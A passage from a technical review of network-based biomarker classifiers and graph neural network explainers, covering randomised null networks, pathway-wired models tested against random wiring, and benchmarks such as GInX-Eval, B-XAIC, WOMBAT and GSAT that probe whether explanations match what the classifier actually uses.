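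The synergy score can even favour suppressors. In the earlier example of two brain edges, the informative edge has an AUC of 0.94 alone, and adding the suppressor raises the AUC above 0.99. The suppressor's own AUC of 0.5 would lower the pair's final ranking, but its synergy and correlation with the other edge would raise it.

Some evidence about SyNet comes from outside the outcome data. Of the 3,544 links among its 300 leading genes, 1,182 were also among the strongest links in a network specific to breast tissue, far more than expected by chance. Many of the paired genes therefore probably work together. But the twelve genes with the most links in SyNet all have roles in cell division, so the network may largely reflect the proliferation signal that Venet and colleagues described.

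### Neural networks wired by pathways

Pathway-wired neural networks, such as the prostate cancer model P-NET, build biological knowledge into the classifier itself. An ordinary neural network connects every input to every unit in the next layer, and a pathway-wired one keeps only the connections that a database supports. We can write the values of the pathway units as

$$h=f\big((M\odot W)\,x+b\big),$$

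where *x* contains the gene activities, *W* the weights, *b* a constant for each unit, and *f* is a nonlinear function. *M* is a mask with a 1 where a gene belongs to a pathway and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so every weight outside the known pathways becomes zero.

*Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* describes a colorectal cancer model with 9,749 genes and 1,792 pathways. A fully connected layer would have about 17.5 million connections, but the pathway mask leaves 76,925, or 0.44%. The mask makes the network much sparser, which reduces the risk of fitting noise in a small dataset, and it also makes the remaining connections follow biological knowledge. If the masked network predicts better than a fully connected one, either change could be the reason.

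*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of biological wiring from that of sparsity by comparing 15 published models with randomly wired versions. These had the same number of connections per unit, so they were equally sparse. Each model ran on 20 different divisions of its data into training and test sets. Random wiring did significantly better in three models, and there was no significant difference in the other 12.

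The three advantages for random wiring were small. For example, the average AUC of DeepKEGG, a model that predicts whether cancer will return, was 0.892 with real pathways and 0.897 with random ones. More importantly, biological wiring had no detectable advantage in any of the 15. If anything, the comparison favored biological wiring, because Caranzano and colleagues gave the random versions training settings chosen for the biological ones. For five models, they also created 30 different random wirings and found that the original random one had not performed unusually well by chance.

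A database of disease genes listed 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 most important input features as related to tumours, compared with 20 when the wiring was random. In a model of Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes had significantly higher importance than other genes whether the wiring was biological or random. The information about these genes must therefore have come mainly from the patients' data. If experts recognise familiar genes in such a list, that does not support the pathways the designer put into the model.

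Comparing features does not establish what the pathway units mean. In a randomly wired network, a unit labelled "DNA repair" receives input from genes unrelated to DNA repair, but it can still get a high importance score. To interpret a high score for the real DNA repair unit, a researcher needs to know how high units with the same number of random genes tend to score.

Studies disagree about whether randomising P-NET's connections lowers its performance. Pedersen and colleagues found that it clearly did, according to *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers on such models. Caranzano and colleagues found almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.899 for the biological connections and between 0.887 and 0.896 for three random versions. The two studies may have randomised the connections differently.

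The two best methods in *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* both use pathways, and the paper links this design to high accuracy and stability. But one of them, DeepKEGG, did slightly better with random pathways in the study by Caranzano and colleagues, so its success in the benchmark may come from other parts of its design. Unlike a ranking of different models, randomising one part of a single model can separate these influences. According to Selby and colleagues, 54 of the 86 papers compared their model with a neural network that did not use biological knowledge. That comparison is informative about biology only if the other network is equally sparse.

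### Building a fair null network

A null network should keep everything except the property that the researcher claims is important. If the claim is that interactions between particular proteins help to predict metastasis, the null network should have the same proteins, each with the same number of links, but connect them at random. A standard method is to pick two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B, which leaves each protein with as many links as before. After thousands of such swaps, few of the original links remain.

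The studies in this section used several kinds of randomisation, which test different claims.

| Randomisation | What stays the same | What changes | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the gene names | The entire shape of the network | Each gene's partners and number of links | Staiger and colleagues; Le Morvan and colleagues |
| Rewire the links | The genes and each gene's number of links | Which genes are partners | Allahyar and colleagues |
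| Rewire a neural network | The number of connections per unit | Which genes feed into which pathway | Caranzano and colleagues |
| Draw random gene sets | The number of genes in the set | Which genes are in the set | Venet and colleagues |

Swapping links also breaks up clusters, which are groups of proteins that nearly all interact with one another. If the classifier performs better with the real network than with the swapped one, the reason may be that the real network has clusters, regardless of which proteins are in them. Shuffling the protein names preserves the clusters but changes how many links each protein has. A researcher may need both types of null network to narrow down the explanation.

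Research on the fruit fly's brain shows that whether real wiring beats random wiring depends on how the random wiring is made. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that matching only the numbers of nodes and edges is usually not enough. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared models built on the fly's real wiring with four kinds of randomised wiring. The real wiring did slightly better than the two kinds that kept both the total length of the connections and the distribution of their lengths, but worse than the two that were free to change one or both. All five reached 100% on a simple colour test, so an easy task would not have revealed these differences.

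The analyst also has to repeat every step on each null network, including the search for subnetworks and any tuning. Otherwise the comparison favors the real network, because those choices were fitted to it alone. This is especially important when judging a single subnetwork. A search from 11,203 seeds will produce some high scores by luck, so the best subnetwork in the real network should be compared with the best one in each null network, not with a random group of genes.

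The number of null networks limits how strong the evidence can be. If *b* out of *N* null networks do at least as well as the real one, the usual estimate of the *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

With ten null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the real network outperforms them all. With 25 it is about 0.04, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Le Morvan and colleagues instead compared the real network with each of ten shuffled networks across 20 divisions of the patients. Their test can show that the real network is better than those ten, but it is less informative about how often another random network would match it.

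### What passing or failing justifies

If random networks do as well as the real one, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the biological links matter. The prediction results then don't support the links drawn in a selected subnetwork, although laboratory experiments may still show that the proteins interact. This applies to the breast cancer subnetworks in the tests by Staiger and colleagues, and to the 15 pathway-wired models in their published form.

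Failing the test does not show that the selected genes are irrelevant to the disease or that protein interactions play no part in it. A better network or a better method might pass. Staiger and colleagues suggest that the databases may contain too many errors and that averaging gene activity may be too crude. Measurements of gene activity also differ from those of proteins, and a process can change without any change in the average activity of its genes. Caranzano and colleagues add that pathway databases are incomplete and do not show how pathways change during a disease.

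Passing this test is evidence that the network contains information about the outcome that the null networks lack. The evidence applies to the network as a whole, and a few useful regions could account for the entire advantage. Passing also does not show that the genes in those regions cause the outcome. In the earlier tumour example, only gene D makes the cancer spread, and gene E is active because D switches it on. If the laboratory measures both genes with some error, averaging D and E cancels part of the error and predicts metastasis better than averaging D with a randomly chosen gene. A network that correctly links D to E will therefore beat a shuffled one, and the search will select E along with D.

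## Do explanation methods find the subgraph that the classifier uses?

Comparing a classifier with null networks shows whether its links help it predict, but not which links it used for a particular decision. In a sparse linear model, the weights identify those links, but for a GNN researchers usually rely on a post-hoc explainer. If the explainer picks the wrong subgraph, even the claim that the classifier uses that subgraph is false, and there is little reason to look for a mechanism in it.

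### Three explainers

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small subgraph that is enough to preserve the GNN's prediction. It starts from the mutual information objective but uses the GNN's own prediction in place of the true label. To avoid searching every subgraph, it adjusts a mask over the edges.

1. Give each edge a number *M<sub>ij</sub>* and convert it to a weight σ(*M<sub>ij</sub>*) between 0 and 1.
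2. Multiply every edge by its weight and run the GNN on the result.
3. Adjust the numbers slightly to lower the loss below, and repeat from step 2.
4. When the loss stops falling, delete the edges with low weights. The remaining edges are the explanation.

The loss is

$$-\log P\big(\hat y\mid A\odot\sigma(M)\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{i,j}\sigma(M_{ij})+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}h\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big),$$

where *A* is the table of edges and ŷ is the GNN's original prediction. The first term is small if the masked graph still leads to that prediction. The second charges for every edge the mask keeps. The function *h* is largest for a weight of 0.5, so the third term pushes weights towards 0 or 1. Suppose the GNN gives its prediction a probability of 0.95, and λ₁ is 0.05. If deleting an edge lowers the probability to 0.94, the first term rises by only 0.01 and the edge goes. If deleting it lowers the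 probability to 0.60, the term rises by 0.46 and the edge stays.

This loss rewards confidence in the prediction, so minimising it can remove evidence against that prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, for a simple model that adds up contributions from neighbouring nodes, the best mask keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions. The explanation would omit a chemical group that lowered the GNN's predicted probability that a compound is toxic, even though the output depends on that group. Fractional weights are another concern, because no molecule in the training data has a bond at 40% strength. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) discusses this as the "introduced evidence" problem.

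GNNExplainer has to start again for every graph. PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains a second neural network that can explain many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the lists of numbers that the GNN has computed for the two end nodes after its last round of message passing, and returns a score ω. Training converts the score into a random weight,

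$$\hat e=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\omega}{\tau}\right),$$

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. When τ is close to zero, the weight is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and an edge with ω = 2 is present about 88% of the time. The GNN then runs on the randomly weighted graph, and training adjusts the second network to bring the GNN's output closer to its original prediction. After training on many graphs, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new graph in one step.

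Integrated Gradients does not search for a subgraph. It gives every input feature a share of the output by moving gradually from a blank input *x*′ to the real input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the output *f* is to feature *i* at each point along the path. Suppose a classifier outputs the number of nitro groups in a molecule, capped at 1, and a molecule has two. The ordinary gradient is zero for both groups, because the output is at its maximum and a small change to either group has no effect. Along the path, though, the output rises until both groups are at half strength and then stays level. Each group therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

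### Necessity and sufficiency

Fidelity measures whether a classifier's output depends on a reported subgraph *S*. It has a version for necessity, which removes the subgraph, and one for sufficiency, which removes everything else:

$$\text{Fid}^{+}=f(G)-f(G\setminus S),\qquad \text{Fid}^{-}=f(G)-f(S).$$

A good explanation has a high Fid⁺, because the output falls when the subgraph is removed, and a low Fid⁻, because the subgraph alone is enough to preserve the output. A subgraph can score well on one measure and badly on the other. The table shows the results for two simple classifiers that output 1 or 0, each applied to a molecule for which it outputs 1.

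| The classifier outputs 1 if the molecule has | Reported subgraph | Fid⁺ | Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one nitro group (this molecule has two) | One nitro group | 0 | 0 |
| At least one nitro group (this molecule has two) | Both nitro groups | 1 | 0 |
| Both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group | The fluorine atom | 1 | 1 |
| Both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group | Both | 1 | 0 |

Someone who measured only necessity would conclude from the first row that the nitro group is irrelevant, and would not notice that the explanation in the third row is incomplete. The entire molecule also gets perfect scores on both measures, so fidelity is informative only for subgraphs of limited size.

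### Graphs unlike any in the training data

Deleting part of a graph can change a classifier's output either because the classifier used that part or because the remaining graph is so unusual that the output is unreliable. For example, if only a nitro group remains, a classifier trained on whole molecules receives a kind of input that was not in its training data.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found this problem in MUTAG, a small dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations. When they gave the GNN only the explanatory fragments of toxic molecules, its internal representations of the fragments resembled those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified them as non-toxic. These explanations failed the sufficiency measure even though they were valid toxic fragments.

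They also scored three artificial explainers. "Truth" marks the edges that the dataset's creators consider important, "Inverse" marks all the others, and "Random" assigns importance at random. Inverse had by far the best fidelity on a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and Random scored highest on a synthetic dataset with planted motifs. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with known explanations except one. This could be partly because the GNNs did not use the edges the creators had in mind, and we cannot rule this out from fidelity alone. The rankings also depended on whether the researchers deleted edges or set their weights to zero.

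GInX-Eval tries to remove the problem by letting the GNN get used to damaged graphs. The researchers delete a fraction *t* of the edges from every training and test graph, starting with those the explainer considers most important. They then continue training the GNN on the damaged training graphs and measure

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{accuracy on the damaged test graphs}.$$

A good explainer should produce a high score after few deletions. Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic graphs that contained a house-shaped motif or a grid. Deleting edges outside the motifs lowered accuracy only when they did not retrain the classifier. With retraining, accuracy fell sharply when they deleted the motifs' edges.

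But the retrained GNN can base its decisions on different edges from the original one. The test can therefore make an edge look unnecessary just because another edge can replace it, as with genes D and E in the tumour example. The deletions can also reveal the label. If an explainer marks ring bonds in toxic molecules and chain bonds in the others, deleting the marked bonds can let the retrained GNN recognise toxic molecules by their broken rings.

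GInX-Eval ranked GNNExplainer above Integrated Gradients, which did no better than random guessing. This result is weaker than it sounds because, on every dataset except one, deleting random edges reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the known important ones. Even a perfect explainer would therefore barely have beaten chance. Removing half of MUTAG's edges at random still left accuracy at 85%. Many edges in these graphs seem redundant, and it is hard to distinguish between redundant edges by measuring accuracy after deleting them.

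### Comparing explanations with planted motifs

Another way to test an explainer is to plant a motif in random graphs, let the motif determine the labels, and check whether the explainer finds it. Ying and colleagues introduced this test and reported up to 43.0% higher explanation accuracy for their explainer than for alternative methods. Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer improved AUC by up to 24.7% over the leading method. These figures measure agreement with the planted motif, and they measure faithfulness only if the GNN uses the whole motif.

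*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways this assumption can fail, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises them. One involves bias terms, which are constants that a neural network adds whatever the input. If every graph contains either a house or a cycle, a GNN only has to recognise houses and can label everything else "cycle" by default. If it does, an explainer that highlights the cycle will match the planted motif but misdescribe the GNN. *DT+GNN* (2022) found a real case by building a GNN out of decision trees, which people can read. On a dataset of houses and cycles, the model learned to recognise only houses.

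Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. A house consists of a square with a triangular roof, and if triangles are rare elsewhere in the graphs, the GNN may use only the triangle. A faithful explainer would then score lower because it leaves out the square. The GNN may also never have learned the motif, in which case its explanation should not contain it. Poor accuracy can reveal this, but a GNN that hasn't learned the motif can still be accurate if it has learned something else that correlates with the label.

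The last pitfall is that a trivial explanation may score well. If the motif always surrounds the node whose label the GNN predicts, highlighting that node's nearest neighbours will find much of the motif without using any information about the GNN. Chaszczewicz cites a later comparison in which simple baselines, such as PageRank, a measure of node centrality, almost always beat the specialised explainers on the original synthetic datasets.

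An explanation can match the expected motif even when the classifier relies on something else. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes graphs made of a motif, which determines the label, and a larger base graph. The type of base graph is unrelated to the motif in one version of the data, but the two usually go together in another, so a GNN trained on the second version can use the base graph as a shortcut. PGExplainer highlighted the motif for GNNs trained on either version. For the biased GNN, these explanations were plausible because they showed what a person would expect, but they did not reveal the shortcut.

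*BAGEL* (2022) instead proposes adding the evidence after training. It picks nodes that the GNN gets wrong, adds decoy edges that point to the right answer, and retrains the GNN. If the GNN now gets a node right, it has probably used the decoys, and a good explainer should find them. This gives better evidence than planting a motif and assuming that the GNN uses it, but the GNN may still need only some of the decoys.

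Faber and colleagues responded to the pitfalls with three new synthetic benchmarks, and no explainer did well on all of them.

### Simple rules on real molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) replaced artificial graphs with 50,000 real molecules labelled by seven explicit rules. The simplest rules depend on whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen. The others concern a structure called indole, a list of 480 patterns known to interfere with laboratory tests, the number of rings, and the size of the largest ring.

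They score explainers separately on molecules with and without the pattern. If the pattern is present, the score is the AUC for ranking its atoms above the others. If the pattern is absent, no atom should stand out, so the explainer passes if none of the scores it gives the atoms is an outlier. By the usual rule, an outlier is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third.

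The best GNN was very accurate on most of the tasks, but its explanations were much less accurate. When the pattern was present, Integrated Gradients had an average AUC of 0.85 for atoms, compared with 0.67 for GNNExplainer. When the pattern was absent, Integrated Gradients passed only 39% of the time and GNNExplainer 68%. PGExplainer, which scores only edges, was the best method at finding the right ones, with an AUC of 0.72. But it passed on only 2% of the molecules without a pattern, so a chemist who used it on such a molecule would almost always see some bonds stand out.

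An explainer that gives every atom the same score passes the second test automatically, so passing is not always a sign of quality. A faithful explainer can also fail the test. If a GNN needs two groups and a molecule contains only one of them, that group may raise the GNN's output without changing its decision.

To check that the GNN used the right atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced them with carbon. Unlike deletion, this leaves a complete molecule, though sometimes an unusual one. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from about 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole. For the interference patterns it fell from 94% to 40%, so the GNN may have partly used other features. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a trained GNN relies only on the intended structure. An explanation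 method might therefore score poorly on their benchmark because the GNN relied on something else.

### Classifiers with a known rule

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid this uncertainty by not training the GNNs at all. They chose 14 chemical motifs and set the weights of a GNN by hand to detect each one. Every atom starts with a code for its element and number of hydrogens, and every bond with a code for its type. The message from atom *i* to atom *j* is

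$$m_{ij}=a_i\odot b_j\odot c_{ij},$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* checks the sender, *b<sub>j</sub>* the receiver and *c<sub>ij</sub>* the bond. Each check multiplies the relevant code by the hand-set weights and then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If any check gives zero, no message gets through.

One of the smallest motifs is the group found in aldehydes, a carbon with exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. In propanal, CH₃–CH₂–CH=O, the message from the oxygen activates one feature of the CH carbon, and the message from the CH₂ carbon activates another. The GNN predicts that the motif is present if any atom has both features. The correct explanation is therefore known to be the oxygen, the CH carbon and the CH₂ carbon. The CH₃ carbon should score lower than all three.

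Matuszek and colleagues tested each GNN on more than five million molecules without its motif, including many chosen because they resembled it, and on molecules with the motif. The GNNs made no mistakes. They then built two versions of each GNN that differ only in the readout. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the product of atom *i*'s final features, the readouts are

$$r_1=\max_i p_i,\qquad r_2=\text{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_i\text{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Big).$$

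Both versions give a positive result exactly when some atom has every required feature, so they make the same decisions. A perfect explainer would rank the atoms the same way for both. The table shows the average AUC (0.5 is chance) for atoms in molecules that contain the motif. It also includes the B-XAIC results and a test by Matuszek and colleagues with a more ordinary type of GNN.

| Explainer | WOMBAT, readout *r*₁ | WOMBAT, readout *r*₂ | WOMBAT, ordinary GNN | B-XAIC |
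|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.649 | 0.83 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.85 |
| SubgraphX (searches for influential subgraphs) | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.656 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.708 | 0.67 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 | 0.72 (edges) |

Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect with *r*₂, ranking the atoms correctly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. With *r*₁ it was less accurate than Shapley value sampling. The maximum in *r*₁ causes this drop, because when a molecule contains two copies of a motif, the gradient passes through only one and the other gets no credit. The plain gradient is instead less accurate with *r*₂, because the readout's output has already reached its ceiling of 1, as in the example with two nitro groups.

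GNNExplainer and PGExplainer gave every atom the same score on 13 of the 14 motifs, so their AUC was exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. A user would notice this failure, but wouldn't notice when an explanation highlights the wrong atoms.

### Tracing the errors

Because Matuszek and colleagues knew what each weight was for, they could trace many of the errors to their source. PGExplainer takes only the nodes' final numbers as input, and in these GNNs the final numbers for most atoms are all zeros. A bond between two such atoms gets the same score whether or not it belongs to the motif, and training cannot change that. Training was also unreliable. On one of the simplest motifs, the best settings from a systematic search worked in only one of seven runs.

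PGExplainer did almost perfectly on the aldehyde motif, but it had learned a shortcut. It checked only for a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, because such a carbon nearly always has the motif's remaining single bond to something else. It therefore highlighted formyl anions, rare fragments that lack this single bond and so do not contain the motif.

The failure of GNNExplainer is harder to explain. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule, and none identified the right atoms. They suspected that the sharp on-off behaviour of their GNNs made it hard to adjust the mask gradually, but switching to smoother calculations did not help.

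Integrated Gradients made mistakes of another kind. One motif includes a nitrogen atom bonded to carbons, and its GNN has separate units for nitrogens with three carbons and with four. When every input is at a fraction α of its full strength, the unit for four carbons has the value

$$\text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3).$$

Each message is α³ because it is the product of three checks. The unit is inactive until α reaches about 0.91, then responds to all four carbons, including one outside the motif. If that extra carbon were removed, the GNN would still detect the motif through the other unit. But Integrated Gradients passes through inputs in which every atom is slightly too weak, where the extra carbon does affect the output, and never compares the molecule with and without that carbon. As a result, about 15% of molecules with this motif got an imperfect ranking. Like deletion, the method relies on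 molecules that do not exist, in this case ones whose atoms are all at 95% strength.

### The same rule with different weights

Matuszek and colleagues also wrote three other GNNs that detected the aldehyde motif without error on a million molecules. In one, the final numbers of a single atom marked the motif's location, and PGExplainer was perfect. Another moved that marker to the neighbouring atoms, and PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly in only 5% of molecules. The third passed information back and forth between neighbouring atoms for several rounds without using it. On this GNN, Integrated Gradients assigned some importance to atoms outside the motif and ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules.

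It is debatable whether Integrated Gradients is wrong about the last GNN. The calculation uses numbers from those other atoms, but the decision doesn't depend on them, because the motif is necessary and sufficient for it. Highlighting them could therefore mislead a reader, who will probably assume that changing a highlighted atom could change the decision. In a trained GNN, where nobody knows the rule, a blurred explanation could come from a complicated rule or from a simple rule that the GNN calculates inefficiently.

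The test with an ordinary GNN shows how much the results depend on the GNN's design. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of GINEConv layers, a widely used type, to detect molecules with both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbonyl group. This GNN made no errors on about a million molecules. The AUC of Integrated Gradients fell to 0.71, no better than GNNExplainer, and neither method ranked the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. One reason is that this GNN represents oxygen by zeros, which is identical to the blank input that Integrated Gradients starts from. Oxygen therefore gets no credit, although the GNN needs it to recognise the carbonyl group.

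Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank explainers. Its main GNNs have an unusual architecture, and the researchers make no claim about how common these failures are in trained GNNs. The 14 motifs also contain no rings, because standard message passing cannot detect rings in general. Only about a third of the 4,860 patterns in the original collection met this condition, and the excluded ones include the aromatic rings found in many drugs. The AUC measures only whether the right atoms rank highest, so even with a perfect ranking, a chemist who doesn't know the answer has to decide where the explanation ends.

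### Choosing an explainer

Published comparisons disagree on the best explainer. GInX-Eval ranks GNNExplainer above Integrated Gradients, but the main WOMBAT tests rank them the other way round. In B-XAIC, Integrated Gradients did better on molecules that contain the pattern and GNNExplainer did better on those that do not. Chaszczewicz found similar disagreement among earlier studies, where SubgraphX came first in some and simple gradients in others, and the best method could change with the dataset or the type of GNN. The tests also measure different things. GInX-Eval measures how much worse a GNN performs when it is retrained without the deleted edges, while WOMBAT compares the explanation with the rule that a fixed GNN follows. WOMBAT's comparison is more relevant to whether an explanation finds the subgraph that the classifier uses, but it requires already knowing the rule.

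Mathematical guarantees are not enough to decide which method to use. The scores from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the outputs for the real and blank inputs. Chaszczewicz cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that have this property and also treat sums of models consistently, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. According to the theorem, without further assumptions, users of these methods cannot generally do better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. A positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output.

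A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an explainer will work on another GNN. Researchers can get better evidence by training a GNN of the same design on their own graphs, with labels from a simple rule, and checking whether the explainer recovers that rule. They can then test the subgraph it reports for their real classifier by altering that subgraph while keeping the whole graph realistic, as Proszewska and colleagues did when they replaced atoms with carbon. If such changes seldom alter the output, the classifier may have redundant evidence elsewhere in the graph. Researchers can check for this by changing several candidate parts together before they reject the explanation.

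## Are classifiers that report their own subgraph more reliable?

A post-hoc explainer has to infer what a trained classifier responds to, and it can fail even when the classifier follows a simple rule. Self-explaining GNNs are meant to avoid this step by making the selected subgraph part of the decision. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen et al., 2023) describes their explanations as faithful by design, "at least on paper".

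### An extractor and a classifier

A self-explaining GNN of this kind has two parts:

$$f(G)=g(e(G)).$$

The extractor *e* reads the whole graph *G* and gives every edge or node a score between 0 and 1. The high-scoring ones form the explanation, *R* = *e*(*G*). The classifier *g* then predicts the label from *R*. Developers train the two parts together, with an objective that rewards accurate predictions and penalises explanations that are too large or retain too much information.

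The argument for faithfulness is that if *g* receives only *R*, two graphs with the same *R* must get the same prediction. Anything outside *R* can affect the output only by changing which subgraph the extractor selects.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give another reason to train the subgraph selector and the classifier together. A classifier trained only on whole graphs may not extract all the information in the fragments a post-hoc explainer gives it. When they trained PGExplainer for longer on mutagenic compounds, its loss fell but its explanations got worse. A user who did not already know the correct explanation could not have told when to stop training.

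### Random edge dropping in GSAT

Their own method is called Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). For the edge between nodes *u* and *v*, the extractor calculates a probability *p<sub>uv</sub>*. Each time the graph comes up in training, GSAT keeps the edge with that probability and otherwise drops it. The classifier predicts the label from the graph that remains, *G<sub>S</sub>*. Training minimises the average of

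$$-\log P(Y\mid G_S)+\beta\sum_{(u,v)}c(p_{uv}),$$

where the charge for an edge with probability *p* is

$$c(p)=(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}+p\log\frac{p}{r}.$$

The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The second term penalizes every edge whose probability differs from a fixed value *r* (0.7 by default), and β scales this penalty.

An edge with a probability of 0.7 incurs no penalty, and an edge that GSAT always keeps incurs a penalty of log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. The penalty for always dropping an edge is larger, 1.20, because a systematic omission also gives the classifier information about the original graph. Suppose that the label depends on a ring of five edges. If each has a probability of 0.7, the complete ring survives only 17% of the time, and the classifier often lacks the information it needs to predict the label. Raising all five probabilities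 to 1 adds about 1.8β to the loss and keeps the ring intact every time. Raising the probability of an irrelevant edge doesn't improve predictions, so it tends to stay near 0.7. After training, the edges with probabilities close to 1 are the explanation.

On three datasets with known or annotated patterns, GSAT scored edges much more accurately than the post-hoc methods. Its AUC was 0.996 for mutagenic compounds, compared with 0.62 for GNNExplainer and 0.61 for PGExplainer. The three methods' AUCs were, in the same order, 0.99, 0.67 and 0.85 for graphs with a house or a cycle, and 0.83, 0.59 and 0.69 for handwritten digits. As with planted motifs, these AUCs measure agreement with the expected pattern, which may not be what the GNN uses.

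Miao and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the information bottleneck objective from which they derived GSAT, *I*(*S*;*Y*) − β*I*(*S*;*G*). Suppose every graph contains a subgraph *G*\* that determines the label, apart from independent noise, and that the label without the noise also determines *G*\*. Then selecting *G*\* maximises the objective for any β between 0 and 1. The second condition is restrictive. They note that either an –OH group or an –NH₂ group can make a molecule soluble, so knowing that a molecule is soluble isn't enough to tell which group it contains.

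In GSAT, the classifier also receives more than the subgraph that researchers publish as the explanation, which is only the highest-scoring part of the input. An edge with a probability of 0.7 is present in most training rounds. After training, models of this type usually replace random dropping with fixed weights, so the classifier still receives that edge at 70% strength.

Cutting off the lower scores may partly explain some disappointing early results. Christiansen and colleagues tested GISST, an earlier model that also scores edges and penalises large explanations. For molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, they replaced each molecule with GISST's explanation and ran the model again. This changed whether the prediction was correct in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for random subgraphs of the same size. The results varied a lot between training runs, so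 GISST was not clearly worse than the random subgraphs, but there was no sign that it was better. On graphs with a house or a cycle, GISST did better than the random subgraphs, changing whether the prediction was correct in 14% of cases compared with 32%.

### How an irrelevant node can encode the answer

A more basic problem would remain even if the classifier received exactly the reported subgraph. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with graphs of red and blue nodes connected at random. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one unlinked green node and one unlinked violet node, so their presence cannot help predict the label.

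Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects only the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and only the violet node otherwise. The classifier outputs "negative" when it receives green and "positive" when it receives violet. Every prediction is correct, but the explanations are useless because they never include the red and blue nodes, on which the model's decision entirely depends.

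The explanation describes *g*, which responds only to green and violet. It doesn't explain *f*, because the extractor has already determined the prediction and *g* only decodes it. The code is also arbitrary, since another model could use violet for negative graphs and green for positive ones, with the same accuracy and the opposite explanations.

The extractor can do this because it reads the entire graph before selecting anything. In the experiments by Azzolin and colleagues, each layer of the GNN also gives every node a summary of the whole graph, so the score of an unconnected node can depend on colours elsewhere in the graph.

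Their theorem states when such a solution is optimal. It makes four assumptions:

- The graph completely determines the label.
- The extractor gives each node either a score of 1 or a fixed low score, which is *r* for GSAT and zero for some other methods.
- At least one node has a score of 1.
- For each label there is a different node that occurs in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues call these nodes an anchor set.

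Under these assumptions, some extractor and classifier pass the label through the anchor nodes and achieve the lowest possible expected loss, including the penalty. The theorem covers five training methods, including GSAT and SMGNN. SMGNN comes from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) and has the same two-part design, but it penalises the average score directly and pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

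In the proof for GSAT, the predictions are perfect, so the first term of the loss is zero. The penalty is zero for every node with a score of *r*, and at least one node must have a score of 1, so selecting a single node gives the smallest possible penalty. With *r* = 0.7, this penalty is 0.36β. In a graph with 11 blue and 9 red nodes, highlighting all 20 nodes that determine the label would give a penalty of about 7.1β. The uninformative single-node explanation therefore has a much lower loss.

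An extension of the theorem does not require the same nodes to occur in every graph. The extractor can encode labels with small subgraphs that differ between graphs, provided that every graph contains at least one that encodes its label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, their loss is no higher than that of the correct explanation.

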